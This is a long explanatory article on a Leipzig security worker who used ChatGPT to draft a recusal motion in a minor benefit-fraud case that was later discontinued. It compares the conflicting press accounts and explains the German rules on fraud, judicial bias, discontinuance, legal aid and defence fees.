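# The Leipzig man who used ChatGPT instead of a lawyer and had his criminal case closed

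## What happened in Leipzig and how it was reported

David Hinz, a 41-year-old security worker from Leipzig, faced a criminal accusation of fraud over €242.34 in unemployment benefit. He had no lawyer and used the chatbot ChatGPT to help him write a recusal motion (*Befangenheitsantrag*), a request to remove a judge from a case because there is reason to fear bias. The case later ended in a discontinuance (*Einstellung*), which closes a criminal case without a conviction or an acquittal. In 2026 news outlets in several countries reported that Hinz had won in court with a chatbot as his lawyer. It is harder to tell whether the chatbot's work had much to do with the result, partly because the reports disagree on some basic facts.

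ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, answers typed questions using a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce plausible new text. It can write pages that look like a lawyer's work even when the law in them is wrong.

The benefit came from the Federal Employment Agency (*Bundesagentur für Arbeit*), which pays unemployment benefit and helps people find jobs. The agency can report suspected fraud, but the public prosecutor, who leads criminal investigations, decides whether to bring charges. A judge decides on guilt and penalty. A charge of this size would normally go to the local court (*Amtsgericht*), the lowest German criminal court, where a single judge usually hears minor cases. The fuller press accounts don't name the judge or the prosecutor.

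### From the overpayment to the closed file

Hinz was receiving unemployment benefit while looking for work. He started a new job about a week earlier than expected, and the agency kept paying him for another seven days, according to *German man wins court case for the first time with ChatGPT*, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's retelling of a report by Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international broadcaster. The sum of €242.34 is consistent with this account, because German unemployment insurance pays by the calendar day and seven days at €34.62 comes to exactly that amount.

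Hinz called the discrepancy a misunderstanding, but the authorities treated it as fraud, and the court set a hearing for March 2025. The court also refused him a free defender, and he could not afford a private lawyer, according to Life.ru's *ChatGPT в роли адвоката помог немцу выиграть суд и закрыть уголовное дело* (2026), the Russian news site's summary of an article in the German tabloid *Bild*. In German criminal procedure, a free defender means appointed defence counsel (*Pflichtverteidiger*), whom the court assigns only in cases where the law requires a defence lawyer.

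Hinz spent months asking ChatGPT about his rights. The Podium Media's *Man Uses AI Chatbot to Defend Himself in Court*, an English-language retelling of an article in the news magazine *Der Spiegel*, describes the results in the most detail. The recusal motion was long, full of bullet points and written in imitation legal language. In it, Hinz alleged a series of violations, including breaches of due process and of the judge's duty of neutrality. Some of its legal references were wrong, and some of the court rulings it cited did not exist.

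According to UNN, the motion succeeded in October 2025. The case then ended under the principle of discretionary prosecution (*Opportunitätsprinzip*), which lets German authorities drop minor cases even though an offence may have been committed. Hinz paid no fine and has no criminal record from the case.

He has been consistent about why he fought a case over €242. The Podium Media reports him as stressing that his concern was never the money but that a fraud conviction could have kept him out of work, especially in the security trade, where employers expect a clean record. UNN gives the same reason and adds that he already had trouble finding jobs. The fine might have been modest, but a conviction on his record threatened his living. He credits the chatbot with his success, saying, in Life.ru's rendering of the *Bild* article, "I could never have done this without AI."

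### How the story spread

The coverage came in two waves, both well after the motion had succeeded. The Podium Media had published its version of the *Spiegel* article by 4 May 2026, and UNN had published its version of the DW report by 8 May. Korabelov.info, a local news site from Mykolaiv in southern Ukraine, also retold the DW report.

The second wave of reports began on the afternoon of 25 July, when the Russian weekly *Argumenty i Fakty* published *Житель Германии выиграл суд с помощью ChatGPT вместо адвоката* (2026) ("Resident of Germany wins in court with ChatGPT instead of a lawyer"). The Austrian newspaper Heute published *Mann (41) zieht mithilfe von KI vor Gericht und gewinnt* (2026) less than three hours later. Life.ru's summary of *Bild* appeared the next day.

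Most of these headlines contain a form of the word "win". A reader who saw only those headlines would probably assume that a court had heard the evidence and found Hinz innocent, but none of the fuller accounts describes this. The texts under the headlines are more exact. In its own description of its article, Heute describes the fraud proceedings as "eingestellt" (discontinued). RuNews24.ru's July headline, *Житель Германии добился прекращения дела в суде* (2026), accurately credits Hinz only with getting the case terminated.

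### Where the accounts disagree

Three German newsrooms stand behind the fuller accounts, and their versions differ as follows.

| Point | *Der Spiegel*, retold by The Podium Media | DW, retold by UNN and Korabelov.info | *Bild*, retold by Life.ru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the motion | 40 pages | 18 pages | 18 pages |
| Time spent | Several months of consulting the chatbot | No figure | One week on the motion |
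| Fate of the motion | Court accepted the claim of bias, but not on the strength of the AI-written arguments | Granted in October 2025; Korabelov.info adds that the court agreed with Hinz's arguments | Another judge reviewed the papers |
| Who ended the case | Prosecutors, as not worth pursuing | No detail | The other judge |
| Hinz's dealings with the agency | He spoke of a misunderstanding | He reported the overpayment himself | No mention |

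The 18-page figure for the motion's length is better supported than the 40-page one. UNN and Korabelov.info both rely on DW, so they count as one source, but Life.ru gives the same figure from *Bild*. Only The Podium Media reports 40 pages. That figure may include attachments or a second filing, though no account says so, or it may be a mistake in the retelling. The two figures for time hardly conflict, since Hinz could easily have spent months asking ChatGPT about his situation and one week of that time drafting the motion.

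Most likely, the court removed the first judge in October 2025 and the case was dropped later, before the first press reports in spring 2026. UNN mentions only a "petition" and doesn't explain what Hinz was asking for, so its readers could take the October decision for the end of the case. The other two versions identify the document as a challenge to the judge's impartiality. A successful challenge replaces the judge but doesn't end the case. The Podium Media also places the dropping of the case after the ruling on bias.

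The most important disagreement between the reports is about the court's reasons. Korabelov.info reports that the court agreed with Hinz's arguments. The Podium Media reports that the court accepted there was ground to fear bias, but for some reason other than the quality of what the chatbot wrote. The case is decent evidence that a chatbot can do a defence lawyer's job, at least once, if Korabelov.info is right, but much weaker evidence if The Podium Media is.

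The Podium Media's version deserves more trust here because it draws a distinction that a hurried rewriter would be unlikely to invent and that undercuts its own headline about a man who defended himself and won. Anyone who learned that a court had granted a petition might write Korabelov.info's phrase. UNN, working from the same DW report, says that the petition succeeded and mentions inaccuracies in the chatbot's advice, but does not say that the court was persuaded. Still, The Podium Media does not say how *Der Spiegel* learned the court's reasons, whether from the written ruling, a court spokesperson or one of the experts the magazine consulted.

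The prosecutors and the judge may both have had a part in closing the case. Once a charge has reached a court, a German judge can discontinue a minor case if the prosecutor agrees, so one reporter might credit the prosecutors and another the judge. Life.ru wrote that "another judge" reviewed the documents and closed the case. When a challenge to a judge is contested, a colleague rules on it. Life.ru may have confused that colleague with the judge who then took over the file, or one person may have done both.

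UNN reports that Hinz contacted the agency as soon as he noticed the extra money, and Korabelov.info also says he reported it before he was accused. Neither gives a date. The Podium Media mentions only that he started work earlier than he had reported, which is compatible with a later correction. The timing matters because fraud requires intent, and a man who reports an overpayment unprompted does not appear to have meant to cheat. But DW is the only source for the claim and very probably got it from Hinz himself, and none of these accounts includes a reply from the agency.

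### What the reports leave out

None of the fuller accounts includes a statement from the court, the prosecutor or the Federal Employment Agency, and none quotes the ruling on the recusal motion. Readers therefore cannot tell from the press what the first judge did or said to give reason to fear bias. This is the most serious gap in the record because the recusal depended on that conduct.

The accounts also do not specify whether the case began with a penal order (*Strafbefehl*), a written conviction and penalty that a court issues without a trial and that becomes final unless the accused objects in time. German prosecutors commonly use this route for small offences. The March 2025 hearing date is equally consistent with an ordinary charge and with a penal order to which Hinz had objected. The difference matters to anyone who takes the case as a model. If there was a penal order, Hinz first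 had to avoid a conviction by objecting in time, which can be done in a single sentence, and the long motion mattered only after that.

The reports also do not establish whether the March hearing took place, when Hinz filed the motion, or on what day the case closed. Many procedural steps that no journalist has described could have taken place in the seven months between the hearing date and the October decision.

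### Was it the first such case in Germany?

UNN, which cites DW as the source for its report, calls the Hinz case the first known one of its kind in Germany. Neither Korabelov.info, which retells the same DW report, nor The Podium Media repeats the claim. It is unclear whether DW made the claim or UNN added it.

The claim is very doubtful if it means that nobody in Germany had gone to court with a chatbot's text before. The Podium Media itself reports that lawyers were already seeing more and more clients arrive with AI-written documents. Noxtua's *AI slop in the legal sector* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, relays a German lawyer's account from December 2025 of a custody case. A person without a lawyer had used a language model to attack a court-appointed expert's report in a 38-page brief. The account came two months after the October decision in Leipzig,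 so it does not prove that anyone did this before Hinz, but it does show that other people in Germany were doing much the same thing at about the same time. The lawyer expected to see more of it in the local courts.

Read more narrowly, the claim is that Hinz was the first to succeed, which could be true for Germany at most. Dataconomy's *How one woman beat eviction court using ChatGPT and Perplexity* describes how Lynn White, a tenant in the United States, overturned an eviction with the help of ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. Even within Germany, the claim is nearly impossible to check. Local courts publish few of their decisions, a discontinued case usually leaves no reasoned judgment, and court files seldom show which program helped to write a letter. Someone accused earlier could have done what Hinz did without any journalist hearing of it.

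"First known" is therefore defensible only in the sense that his may be the first German criminal case of this kind to reach a wide public. Schwarzwälder Bote's *Prozess vor dem Amtsgericht Horb* (2026) describes a later case, heard in September 2026 by the local court in Horb, in the Black Forest region. A pensioner charged with incitement to hatred had also used AI to try to avoid paying for a lawyer, but he received a penalty. People like him are missed when looking for the first success, and no one has counted how many came before the Leipzig man.

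## The German rules on charges, biased judges and dropped cases

Hinz's case fell under two statutes: the Criminal Code (*Strafgesetzbuch*, StGB), which defines offences, and the Code of Criminal Procedure (*Strafprozessordnung*, StPO), which regulates how prosecutors and courts deal with them. A person can be convicted of fraud over €242.34, but the StPO contains several shortcuts for minor charges, and one of them ended Hinz's case.

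### When an overpayment becomes fraud

Section 263 of the Criminal Code, as reprinted by the legal publisher Haufe, punishes fraud with up to five years in prison or a fine. Prosecutors have to prove that the accused deceived someone and led that person to believe something false, that the person handed over money because of that belief, and that somebody is poorer as a result. They must also prove that the accused acted intentionally, with the aim of gaining money to which he had no right.

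Loss and error are usually easy to show in a benefit case. The agency paid seven days of benefit to a man who was already working, so it lost €242.34. An official who assumes, without much thought, that a recipient is still unemployed makes the kind of error that section 263 requires. Most of the argument is about deception and intent.

According to The Podium Media, Hinz started work earlier than he had reported, which suggests that he had told the agency about the new job but given a later start date. If he already knew the true date when he did so, he made a false statement, which is the simplest form of deception. If the date was right when he gave it and his employer then moved it to an earlier day, he did not lie, and the accusation has to rest on his failure to correct it.

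Under section 13 of the Criminal Code, a person who fails to act, for example by staying silent, commits an offence only if he had a legal duty to prevent the harm. For people on benefits, that duty comes from section 60 of Book I of the Social Code (*Sozialgesetzbuch*), which requires them to report without delay any change that affects their claim, such as a new job. German criminal courts generally accept this duty as sufficient for section 13. A recipient who starts work, knows that the payments will continue and keeps quiet can therefore commit fraud without saying anything untrue.

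Fraud requires intent. *Vorlesung Wirtschaftssteuerung durch Strafrecht I* (Hefendehl, 2024), a set of lecture notes from the University of Freiburg, defines deception as consciously misleading someone. A person who forgets to report a new job, gets the date wrong or assumes that the new employer has told the agency has been careless, and German law has no offence of negligent fraud. But prosecutors don't need to show that the recipient had an elaborate plan or was certain of the overpayment. A recipient who seriously suspects that the agency is paying him too much and stays silent to keep the money can have the necessary intent.

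Under Book III of the Social Code, a recipient who carelessly reports late commits a lesser, regulatory offence (*Ordnungswidrigkeit*), for which the agency can impose an administrative fine without a criminal conviction. The same seven days and €242.34 can therefore be fraud or just a late report, depending on what the recipient knew and wanted.

The date of the report is often the best evidence on that point. The agency pays unemployment benefit monthly in arrears, so days or weeks can pass between someone's first day at work and the transfer that includes the excess money. If an official reads the report before the transfer, the agency normally avoids the overpayment, and there is no completed fraud. A report made after the transfer can't undo a completed fraud, but it does suggest that the person never meant to cheat. If Hinz reported the overpayment as promptly as UNN describes, prosecutors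 would have needed other evidence that he knew earlier, such as a letter he had ignored or a form on which he had given the wrong date.

A special rule for small sums would not have helped Hinz. Hefendehl's *Vorlesung Strafrecht Besonderer Teil* (2018) lists a formal complaint as a possible requirement in fraud cases, under sections 263(4) and 248a of the Criminal Code. If the loss is very small, prosecutors may act only if the victim files a complaint or they see a special public interest. Courts commonly set the limit at around €50, and Hinz's overpayment was almost five times as much.

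The agency can also reclaim an overpayment under social law, in a separate procedure that requires no proof of fraud. Closing the criminal case does not cancel that debt.

### Defending oneself and the limits of appointed counsel

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an accused person in Germany the right to defend himself. Section 137 of the StPO lets him bring in a lawyer at any stage but does not generally require him to. In a minor case before the local court, a person without a lawyer can file motions, question witnesses and make a closing speech. The StPO does not prevent him from taking advice on the wording of a filing from a friend, a book or a chatbot, although the filing remains his own.

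Section 140 of the StPO sets out the exceptions, in which the accused must have a lawyer and the court appoints one if he has none. *Anforderungen der notwendigen Verteidigung* (2025), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the research service of the German parliament, describes these exceptions. They include trials before a regional court or a local court panel with lay judges, and accusations of a serious crime (*Verbrechen*), one with a minimum sentence of at least a year. They also include proceedings that could end in an occupational ban and several situations involving detention.

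A charge of this size normally meets none of these conditions. It goes to a single judge, and fraud counts as a less serious offence (*Vergehen*) because the court can punish it with a fine. The occupational ban on the list is one that the criminal court itself imposes. A licensing authority may later decide that a convicted person can't work as a security guard, but that is a separate administrative decision.

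In cases outside the list, the general clause in section 140(2) requires the court to appoint counsel if the seriousness of the offence or of the likely consequences calls for it, if the facts or the law are particularly difficult, or if the accused evidently cannot defend himself. Courts generally treat an expected prison sentence of about a year as serious enough. A first conviction over seven days of benefit would carry a much lighter sentence. The factual dispute was also narrow, since it concerned one start date and what one man knew about it.

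Hinz's best argument under the general clause would have been the threat to his livelihood. Courts have sometimes counted serious indirect disadvantages, but they don't do so freely. In *Vorliegen der Voraussetzungen des § 140 Abs. 2 StPO*, the regional court Landgericht Mannheim (2026) held that abstract or merely indirect consequences for an accused person's right to stay in Germany are not enough. It limited the clause to special cases in which the criminal judgment directly affects that right. By analogy, the possibility that an authority might later object to a guard would be a weak ground for appointed counsel. The analogy is limited because the decision was about immigration and came after the events in Leipzig.

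Personal incapacity would have been even harder to argue. LG Nürnberg-Fürth's *Notwendige Verteidigung* (2023) concerned a person with an officially recognised disability, based on behavioural disorders and a learning disability. The regional court required only reasonable doubt about whether he could protect his own interests, not complete inability. The press accounts do not indicate that Hinz was in a similar position. A man who files a long, argued motion would also find it difficult to persuade a judge that he cannot take part in his own defence.

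Section 140 does not list being unable to afford a lawyer as a ground for appointing one, though courts in some other countries do appoint lawyers for that reason. The refusal of a free defender, which Life.ru reported, therefore looks like a routine application of the rule and is poor evidence that the judge was hostile. The German Bundestag's research services found no plans to change the requirements as of October 2025.

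### Penal orders

Many charges of this size never reach a courtroom, because the prosecutor asks for a penal order instead. Under sections 407 to 412 of the StPO, the prosecutor sends the local court a written request that sets out the offence, the evidence and a specific penalty. The judge decides from the file and doesn't have to hear the accused first. The judge refuses the request if the evidence seems too weak, or sets a hearing if there are doubts about deciding without a trial. Otherwise the judge signs the order and the court sends it out.

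The penalty is usually a fine, which German courts calculate in daily units. The number of units depends on the person's guilt, and the value of each unit depends mainly on his net income per day. The press accounts don't report what penalty the prosecutors wanted, but at Hinz's benefit rate of €34.62 a day, a fine of 20 units, for example, would come to about €690, nearly three times the overpayment. A judge can also use a penal order to impose a suspended prison sentence of up to a year, but only if the accused has a lawyer, and the court appoints one if necessary.

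The accused has two weeks from delivery of the order to object, in writing or in person at the court's registry. He needn't give reasons. If he misses the deadline, the order normally becomes a final conviction with the same effect as one after a trial. If he objects in time, the court holds a hearing, where the judge can depart from the order and may impose a heavier penalty. If the accused misses the hearing without a good excuse and sends no lawyer, the court dismisses the objection and the conviction stands.

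The danger in this procedure for a self-represented person is waiting too long to answer the letter. A filing in the third week is too late, however well written, unless he can show that he missed the deadline through no fault of his own.

### Removing a judge for fear of bias

Sections 24 to 28 of the StPO set out the procedure for a recusal motion, and the official English translation, *German Code of Criminal Procedure*, gives them in full. The law automatically bars some judges, such as those who are married to the victim or have already been a witness in the case. Hinz relied on the other ground, fear of bias, which requires a "reason to doubt the impartiality of a judge".

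Courts ask whether a reasonable accused, considering the known facts calmly, would think the judge might be biased. The accused does not have to prove actual bias. Even a fair judge may have to leave the case after telling the accused, before hearing any evidence, that he is obviously guilty. A defendant's purely personal distrust is not enough. An unfavourable ruling is normally not enough either, even if it is legally mistaken, unless it is so wrong that it looks arbitrary. Hinz could not have got far by complaining only that the judge had denied him a free lawyer.

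A motion can also fail because it comes too late. The accused can challenge the judge until the court begins to question the first defendant about his personal circumstances, and he must state all his grounds at once. After that, he may rely only on facts that arose later or that he learned of later, and he must act without delay. Section 25 allows no challenge after the defendant has had the last word.

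Section 26 also requires the accused to substantiate the grounds for the motion, which is less than proving them. He can point to a letter in the file, a witness's written statement or the testimony of the challenged judge, but the accused's own oath does not count. The judge must then give an official statement about the allegations. If Hinz alleged that the judge had made a particular remark, he could ask the judge to confirm or deny it.

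The motion doesn't require much legal prose. An accused person can make it orally and have the registry write it down. A single page could satisfy section 26 if it gives the judge's words, the date and a way to check them. Without a checkable incident, even 18 pages of argument could fail. A fabricated citation doesn't by itself make a motion inadmissible, because the grounds are facts about the judge's conduct, but it can waste the court's time and make the rest of the motion less credible.

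Under section 26a, a challenged criminal judge sitting alone in the local court can reject the motion as inadmissible if it is late, gives no grounds or no means of substantiating them, or is obviously meant to cause delay or serve a purpose unrelated to the case. If the motion passes that check, another judge of the same court decides whether the fear of bias is justified. Under section 27(3), no decision is needed if the challenged judge considers the motion well founded.

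Under that exception, the Leipzig judge may simply have accepted in October that the situation looked bad and stepped aside, in which case there would be no reasoned ruling to quote. Alternatively, a colleague may have granted the motion because of one incident and ignored the rest of the argument. Either explanation fits The Podium Media's account of the court's reasons.

Section 29 of the StPO generally gives the court two weeks from filing to decide on a bias motion, with some extra time if the hearing dates are far apart. If the court kept to two weeks, Hinz filed in late September or October 2025, about half a year after the March hearing date. That would have been in time if the hearing had not yet begun, but otherwise he would have needed a recent incident to base the motion on.

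A contrasting case from Bavaria shows that this inference is fairly weak. Amtsgericht Würzburg (2025) announced that it had rejected recusal motions by a member of the state parliament and his co-accused against the presiding judge of a youth court panel. The two men filed on 18 July and 31 July, and the court decided on 21 August, 34 and 21 days later. The judge assigned to such motions under the court's internal allocation plan found that a reasonable accused would have no grounds to distrust the presiding judge's impartiality. She rejected the motions on their merits, not as late or improper, so the presiding judge stayed on the case.

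If a recusal motion against a judge responsible for the trial is rejected, section 28 lets the accused contest the rejection only together with the eventual judgment. Landgericht Leipzig's *Verfügung vom 17.10.2022* (2022), an order in the criminal case against the singer Gil Ofarim, describes an attempt to do so before the judgment. His lawyers complained to the higher regional court in Dresden about the rejection of several recusal motions, and that court dismissed the complaint as inadmissible.

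Nobody can appeal against a decision that a challenge to a judge is well founded, so it is final immediately. The next judge under the allocation plan takes over, and if the trial has already begun, it has to start again. In Hinz's case, the new judge was free to convict him on the same evidence.

### Four ways for a case to end without a conviction

A court acquits after a trial if the evidence doesn't establish guilt or if what the accused did wasn't a crime. The other three endings are discontinuances. Heinrich and Reinbacher (2025), in a worksheet for law students, explain who must agree to each and when the case can resume. The table combines their account with the cost rules of the StPO.

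| Ending | Who must agree | Who pays | Can the case resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquittal | Nobody; the court decides after a trial | The state normally pays the court costs and the accused's necessary expenses, including a lawyer | After the time for appeal, only on narrow grounds such as a credible confession |
| Lack of evidence, section 170(2) | Nobody; the prosecutor decides | The accused normally pays his own lawyer | Yes, until the limitation period ends |
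| Minor guilt before a charge, section 153(1) | The court, except in the least serious cases; the accused has no say | The accused normally pays his own lawyer | Yes, even without new evidence |
| Minor guilt after a charge, section 153(2) | The prosecutor and, with rare exceptions, the accused | The state pays the court costs; the court can leave the accused to bear his own expenses | Within limits, mainly on new facts or evidence |
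| On conditions, section 153a | The accused, the prosecutor and, with some exceptions before a charge, the court | The accused meets the condition and bears his own expenses | Once he has met the condition, only if the act turns out to be a serious crime |

A case that ends in any of these ways does not normally appear in the Federal Central Criminal Register (*Bundeszentralregister*), the national record of convictions. Prosecutors keep a separate register of proceedings, where a discontinued case can remain for a limited time, but employers cannot access it.

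Prosecutors close a case under Section 170(2) when the investigation has not produced enough evidence to make a conviction likely. This is the best result an accused person can get before a charge, but it is less secure than an acquittal because prosecutors can reopen the case until the limitation period ends. For ordinary fraud that period is five years, and procedural steps such as a charge can restart it.

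Section 153, by contrast, applies when the prosecutor thinks that a conviction is probable, but that the guilt would be minor if a court established it and that no public interest requires prosecution. Heinrich and Reinbacher explain that guilt is minor if it is clearly below the average for offences of the same kind. If a conviction is improbable, the prosecutor must use section 170(2) instead. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2023) also treats the assessment of guilt under section 153 as hypothetical, and it leaves prosecutors wide discretion as long as they do not act arbitrarily.

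So a discontinuance under section 153 leaves the question of guilt open. The presumption of innocence continues to protect the person.

A case over seven days of benefit fits section 153 comfortably. The loss is low for a benefit fraud, and an unprompted report to the agency would reduce the guilt further. A previous conviction for something similar would count against dropping the case, as would a wider problem that prosecutors wanted to deter. Under their guidelines, prosecutors should give a public authority that reported the offence a chance to comment before they drop the case. The Federal Employment Agency could not veto the decision, though, and its own interest in a conviction should not count as the public interest.

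The prosecutors could have used section 153 to drop the case before bringing a charge, without asking the court, because the loss was so small and fraud has no raised minimum penalty. They evidently chose not to. After a charge, the court can still discontinue the case at any stage, including during the trial. Burhoff and Schneider's *Einstellung des Verfahrens, Allgemeines* (2024), a chapter from a handbook for defence lawyers, advises them to seek a discontinuance during the investigation, because courts are usually less inclined to grant one once the trial has begun.

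Section 153a covers cases in which there is a real public interest in prosecution but the accused can satisfy that interest by meeting a condition, usually a payment to a charity or the state. The evidence has to be stronger than under section 153, and the guilt may be somewhat greater. In November 2023 the regional court in Leipzig used this section to provisionally close its case against Ofarim, whom prosecutors had charged over his allegation of antisemitism against a hotel manager. According to Landgericht Leipzig's *Vorläufige Verfahrenseinstellung im Fall Gil Ofarim* (2023), he confessed and apologised in court. Section 153a does not require a confession. The closure would become final only if he paid €10,000 to two organisations within six months.

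Section 153 is the most likely basis for the discontinuance of Hinz's case. Press reports attribute it to the principle of discretionary prosecution, which rules out both an acquittal and section 170(2), and they mention no condition of the kind section 153a requires. The statement that he paid no fine does not by itself rule out section 153a, because a payment under that section is not legally a fine.

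If the court dropped the case under section 153 after a charge, Hinz almost certainly had to consent. By consenting, he would have given up the chance of an acquittal to be certain that the case would end. This was probably a sensible choice for a man worried about his record, and a lawyer might well have recommended it. An acquittal would have brought him little extra money, because he had no lawyer's bill for the state to refund.

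A penal order would give prosecutors another route, which fits the report that they dropped the case. After an objection to a penal order, prosecutors can still withdraw the charge, though they need the accused's consent once the trial has begun. After withdrawing it, they can discontinue the case themselves under section 153(1). In an ordinary case, they cannot withdraw the charge once the court has admitted it for trial. The press accounts are worded too loosely to show which route the Leipzig prosecutors took.

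### What a fraud conviction could do to a security worker

The rules on private security partly support Hinz's fear for his job. Under section 34a of the Trade Regulation Act (*Gewerbeordnung*), a security company needs a permit. An individual guard doesn't hold one, but the authority must check that he is reliable before he starts guarding and at least every five years after that.

The Act lists convictions that normally make a person unreliable, including fraud. The rule applies if, within the past five years, a court has sentenced the person for a listed offence to prison or to a fine of at least 90 daily units. Two smaller fines are also enough. A first conviction over €242.34 would very probably have brought a fine well below 90 units, so the rule would not have applied automatically. The Podium Media reports that a clean criminal record is essential in the security sector, which overstates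 the legal requirement.

Even a small fine could have hurt him, because the authority may look beyond the listed convictions and judge the person as a whole. Dishonesty about money is awkward to explain in a job guarding other people's property. The standard certificate of good conduct (*Führungszeugnis*), which many employers request, generally omits a single fine of up to 90 daily units if the register contains no other penalty. For a guard, however, the authority obtains unrestricted information from the register, where the small fine would appear, usually for five years.

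The authority also asks the police whether they know of anything that casts doubt on the person's reliability, so even a discontinued case can come up. It carries much less weight than a conviction because no court has found that the person did anything wrong. If Hinz had been convicted, a second small fine for a listed offence within the five years would normally have made him legally unreliable.

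## The case for using a chatbot when a lawyer is out of reach

Hinz says he could never have managed without the chatbot, and UNN adds that it cost him nothing. Advocates of access to justice, who want everyone to have a realistic chance of defending their rights, can also argue that a chatbot's imperfect help is better than none. An accused person may lawfully defend himself. In a minor case the state won't give him a lawyer, and a private one costs more than the sum in dispute, so without a chatbot he would have no help at all.

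Most of this holds up for a case like the one in Leipzig. The weak point is "no help at all". Hinz could probably have got some advice cheaply, though hiring someone to conduct his defence would not have been cheap.

### Using a chatbot and being represented by one

Hinz was free to draft his own filing with a chatbot, but the chatbot could not have represented him in court. *WTF*, an article on the German technology site heise online about a man who used an AI avatar in a New York court, notes that an AI may not represent anyone in a German court. It gives several reasons, including the duty to have a lawyer, the chatbot's lack of qualifications and responsibility, and its tendency to invent things. The duty to have a lawyer did not apply to Hinz's minor charge. The others are good reasons to keep a machine from speaking for someone, but Hinz filed the motion himself and remained responsible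 for it.

Many legal systems reserve legal advice for trained professionals, which raises the question of why a chatbot should be free to give it. In Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), Stanford law professor David Engstrom argues that licensing protects people from bad legal services, but that "the problem with any licensure system is access" and that licensing can also prop up lawyers' earnings. He adds that people without lawyers often face institutions such as banks.

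A criminal case is at least as uneven, because a trained prosecutor brings the charge. German procedure reduces the imbalance by requiring judges to investigate the facts on their own initiative, including facts that help the accused, but this does little to reassure someone who thinks the judge is biased.

Lawyers are adopting the technology too. In *The new public defender*, an article for the British newspaper The Independent, Marcus cites a 2024 Stanford analysis in which three out of four lawyers planned to use generative AI in their work. An advocate of wider access could fairly ask why only people who can afford a lawyer should benefit from it. But the tool is riskier for a security guard to use, because he is less able than a lawyer to recognise a wrong answer.

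### The gap in German legal aid

Germany has two main kinds of legal aid for people on low incomes, and neither would have paid for Hinz's defence.

The first, *Prozesskostenhilfe*, pays for civil, family, labour and social court cases if the applicant cannot afford the costs and has a reasonable prospect of success. Some victims who join a prosecution can also apply. The accused cannot use it to pay for a criminal defence, but can apply for help against a claim for damages that the victim has attached to the criminal case.

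The other, *Beratungshilfe*, subsidises legal advice outside court. An applicant with a low enough income usually gets a certificate from the local court, takes it to a lawyer and pays €15. In most areas of law the lawyer can then also write letters and negotiate for the client. In criminal matters, section 2 of the Advice Aid Act (*Beratungshilfegesetz*) allows only advice. The lawyer can explain the accusation and suggest what to do, but the subsidy does not cover a letter to the prosecutor, a recusal motion or representation in court. Because the Act covers help outside court proceedings, a person who applies after the charge has reached the court may get nothing.

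Hinz could have applied for a publicly funded lawyer if the Federal Employment Agency had merely demanded its €242.34 back and he had challenged the demand in a social court. Because the state accused him of a crime over the same money, he could apply for one only if his case met the conditions for appointed defence counsel.

Private legal-expenses insurance would probably not have paid for a lawyer, because standard German policies exclude accusations of offences that a person can commit only intentionally, such as fraud.

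In the United States, the gap in legal help is largely in civil cases. An accused person who faces jail and cannot pay gets a lawyer, but tenants, debtors and dismissed workers usually do not. By one estimate, 90% of low-income Americans lack adequate help with civil legal problems. *GPT, Esquire*, an article published by Georgetown University's law school, says that many people represent themselves because lawyers are expensive and hard to get, and that people without lawyers filed half of all new cases in the federal appeal courts in 2025. Prisoners bring many of those appeals, so the figure is a poor measure of how many ordinary people cannot afford a lawyer. Although Hinz's case was criminal, American arguments for chatbots apply fairly well to someone like him, because he had no more claim to a free lawyer than an American tenant usually has.

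### What a defence lawyer would have cost

The Lawyers' Remuneration Act (*Rechtsanwaltsvergütungsgesetz*) sets a fee range for each stage of a criminal defence. The following table uses the rates in force in March 2025, when the court had scheduled Hinz's hearing. Its figures are for a lawyer who takes the case after the charge and attends one day of trial in the local court.

| Item | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
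|---|---|---|---|
| Taking on the case | €44.00 | €220.00 | €396.00 |
| Conducting it before the local court | €44.00 | €181.50 | €319.00 |
| One day of trial | €77.00 | €302.50 | €528.00 |
| Post and telephone | €20.00 | €20.00 | €20.00 |
| Value-added tax at 19% | €35.15 | €137.56 | €239.97 |
| **Total** | **€220.15** | **€861.56** | **€1,502.97** |

Lawyers normally start from the middle of the range for an average case, which gives about €862, or three and a half times the overpayment. The lowest total is slightly less than the €242.34 overpayment, but a lawyer would rarely handle a contested trial at the minimum rate, and the Act lets lawyers agree a higher fee with the client. Work during the investigation would add about €240 at the middle rate. A lawyer who got the case dropped for good without a trial would earn an extra fee in place of the trial fee, for a total of about €718. Germany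 raised these fees by roughly 9% in June 2025.

The likely fine is a more useful comparison, because that is what a convicted person would have to pay. A fine of 20 daily units at Hinz's benefit rate would have come to €692. With the €155 court fee, a conviction would have cost him about €847, which is €14 less than the lawyer. If he had to bear his own expenses, even a lawyer who was certain to get the case discontinued would have left him slightly worse off financially than if he had been convicted.

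If he had a job and took home €1,800 a month, each unit would be about €60, and a conviction would cost him €1,355 with the court fee. Hiring a lawyer would then be worth the fee only if it raised his chance of avoiding a conviction by about 64 percentage points, leaving aside the refund that normally follows an acquittal. Few lawyers could promise that much. So the access-to-justice argument is right that, on money alone, hiring a lawyer for such a case makes little sense.

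But Hinz was not mainly worried about the money. At Germany's 2025 minimum wage of €12.82 an hour, a month of full-time work pays roughly €2,200 before tax. If a conviction had kept him out of work for even one month, he would have lost more than twice the lawyer's fee. Given what he said was at stake, a lawyer could well have been worth the price.

He may still have been unable to pay the fee. The middle fee equals more than four-fifths of a month's unemployment benefit at his rate, and a lawyer can ask for payment in advance. However, he had started a new job before the hearing date, and the press accounts do not report his pay or savings. Life.ru reports only that private lawyers were too expensive for him. Being unable to pay is a better reason to use a chatbot than the small sum in dispute, because it applies to anyone without savings, however serious the consequences of losing.

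### Was the alternative really no help at all?

Hinz had other options. If his income was low enough and he applied early enough, he could have had subsidized advice from a lawyer for €15. Without the subsidy, a lawyer can charge a consumer at most €190 plus tax (€226.10) for a first consultation, unless they agree on a different fee. The court registry would have written down a recusal motion for him for free, though its staff would not have acted as his lawyers.

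In an hour, a lawyer could have told him whether the evidence of intent looked weak, whether to propose a discontinuance, and whether anything the judge had done was worth challenging. Someone who qualifies for the €15 rate is probably making a mistake if he spends months asking a chatbot about such matters without ever paying for that hour.

The better argument is that a chatbot remains available after the consultation ends. In the Leipzig case, seven months passed between the hearing date and the decision on the motion. During that time, an accused person may receive letters he does not understand, learn new facts or need to write to the court again. Neither the €15 subsidy nor a single consultation covers help for that long. A chatbot can turn a rough account of events into a letter at any hour.

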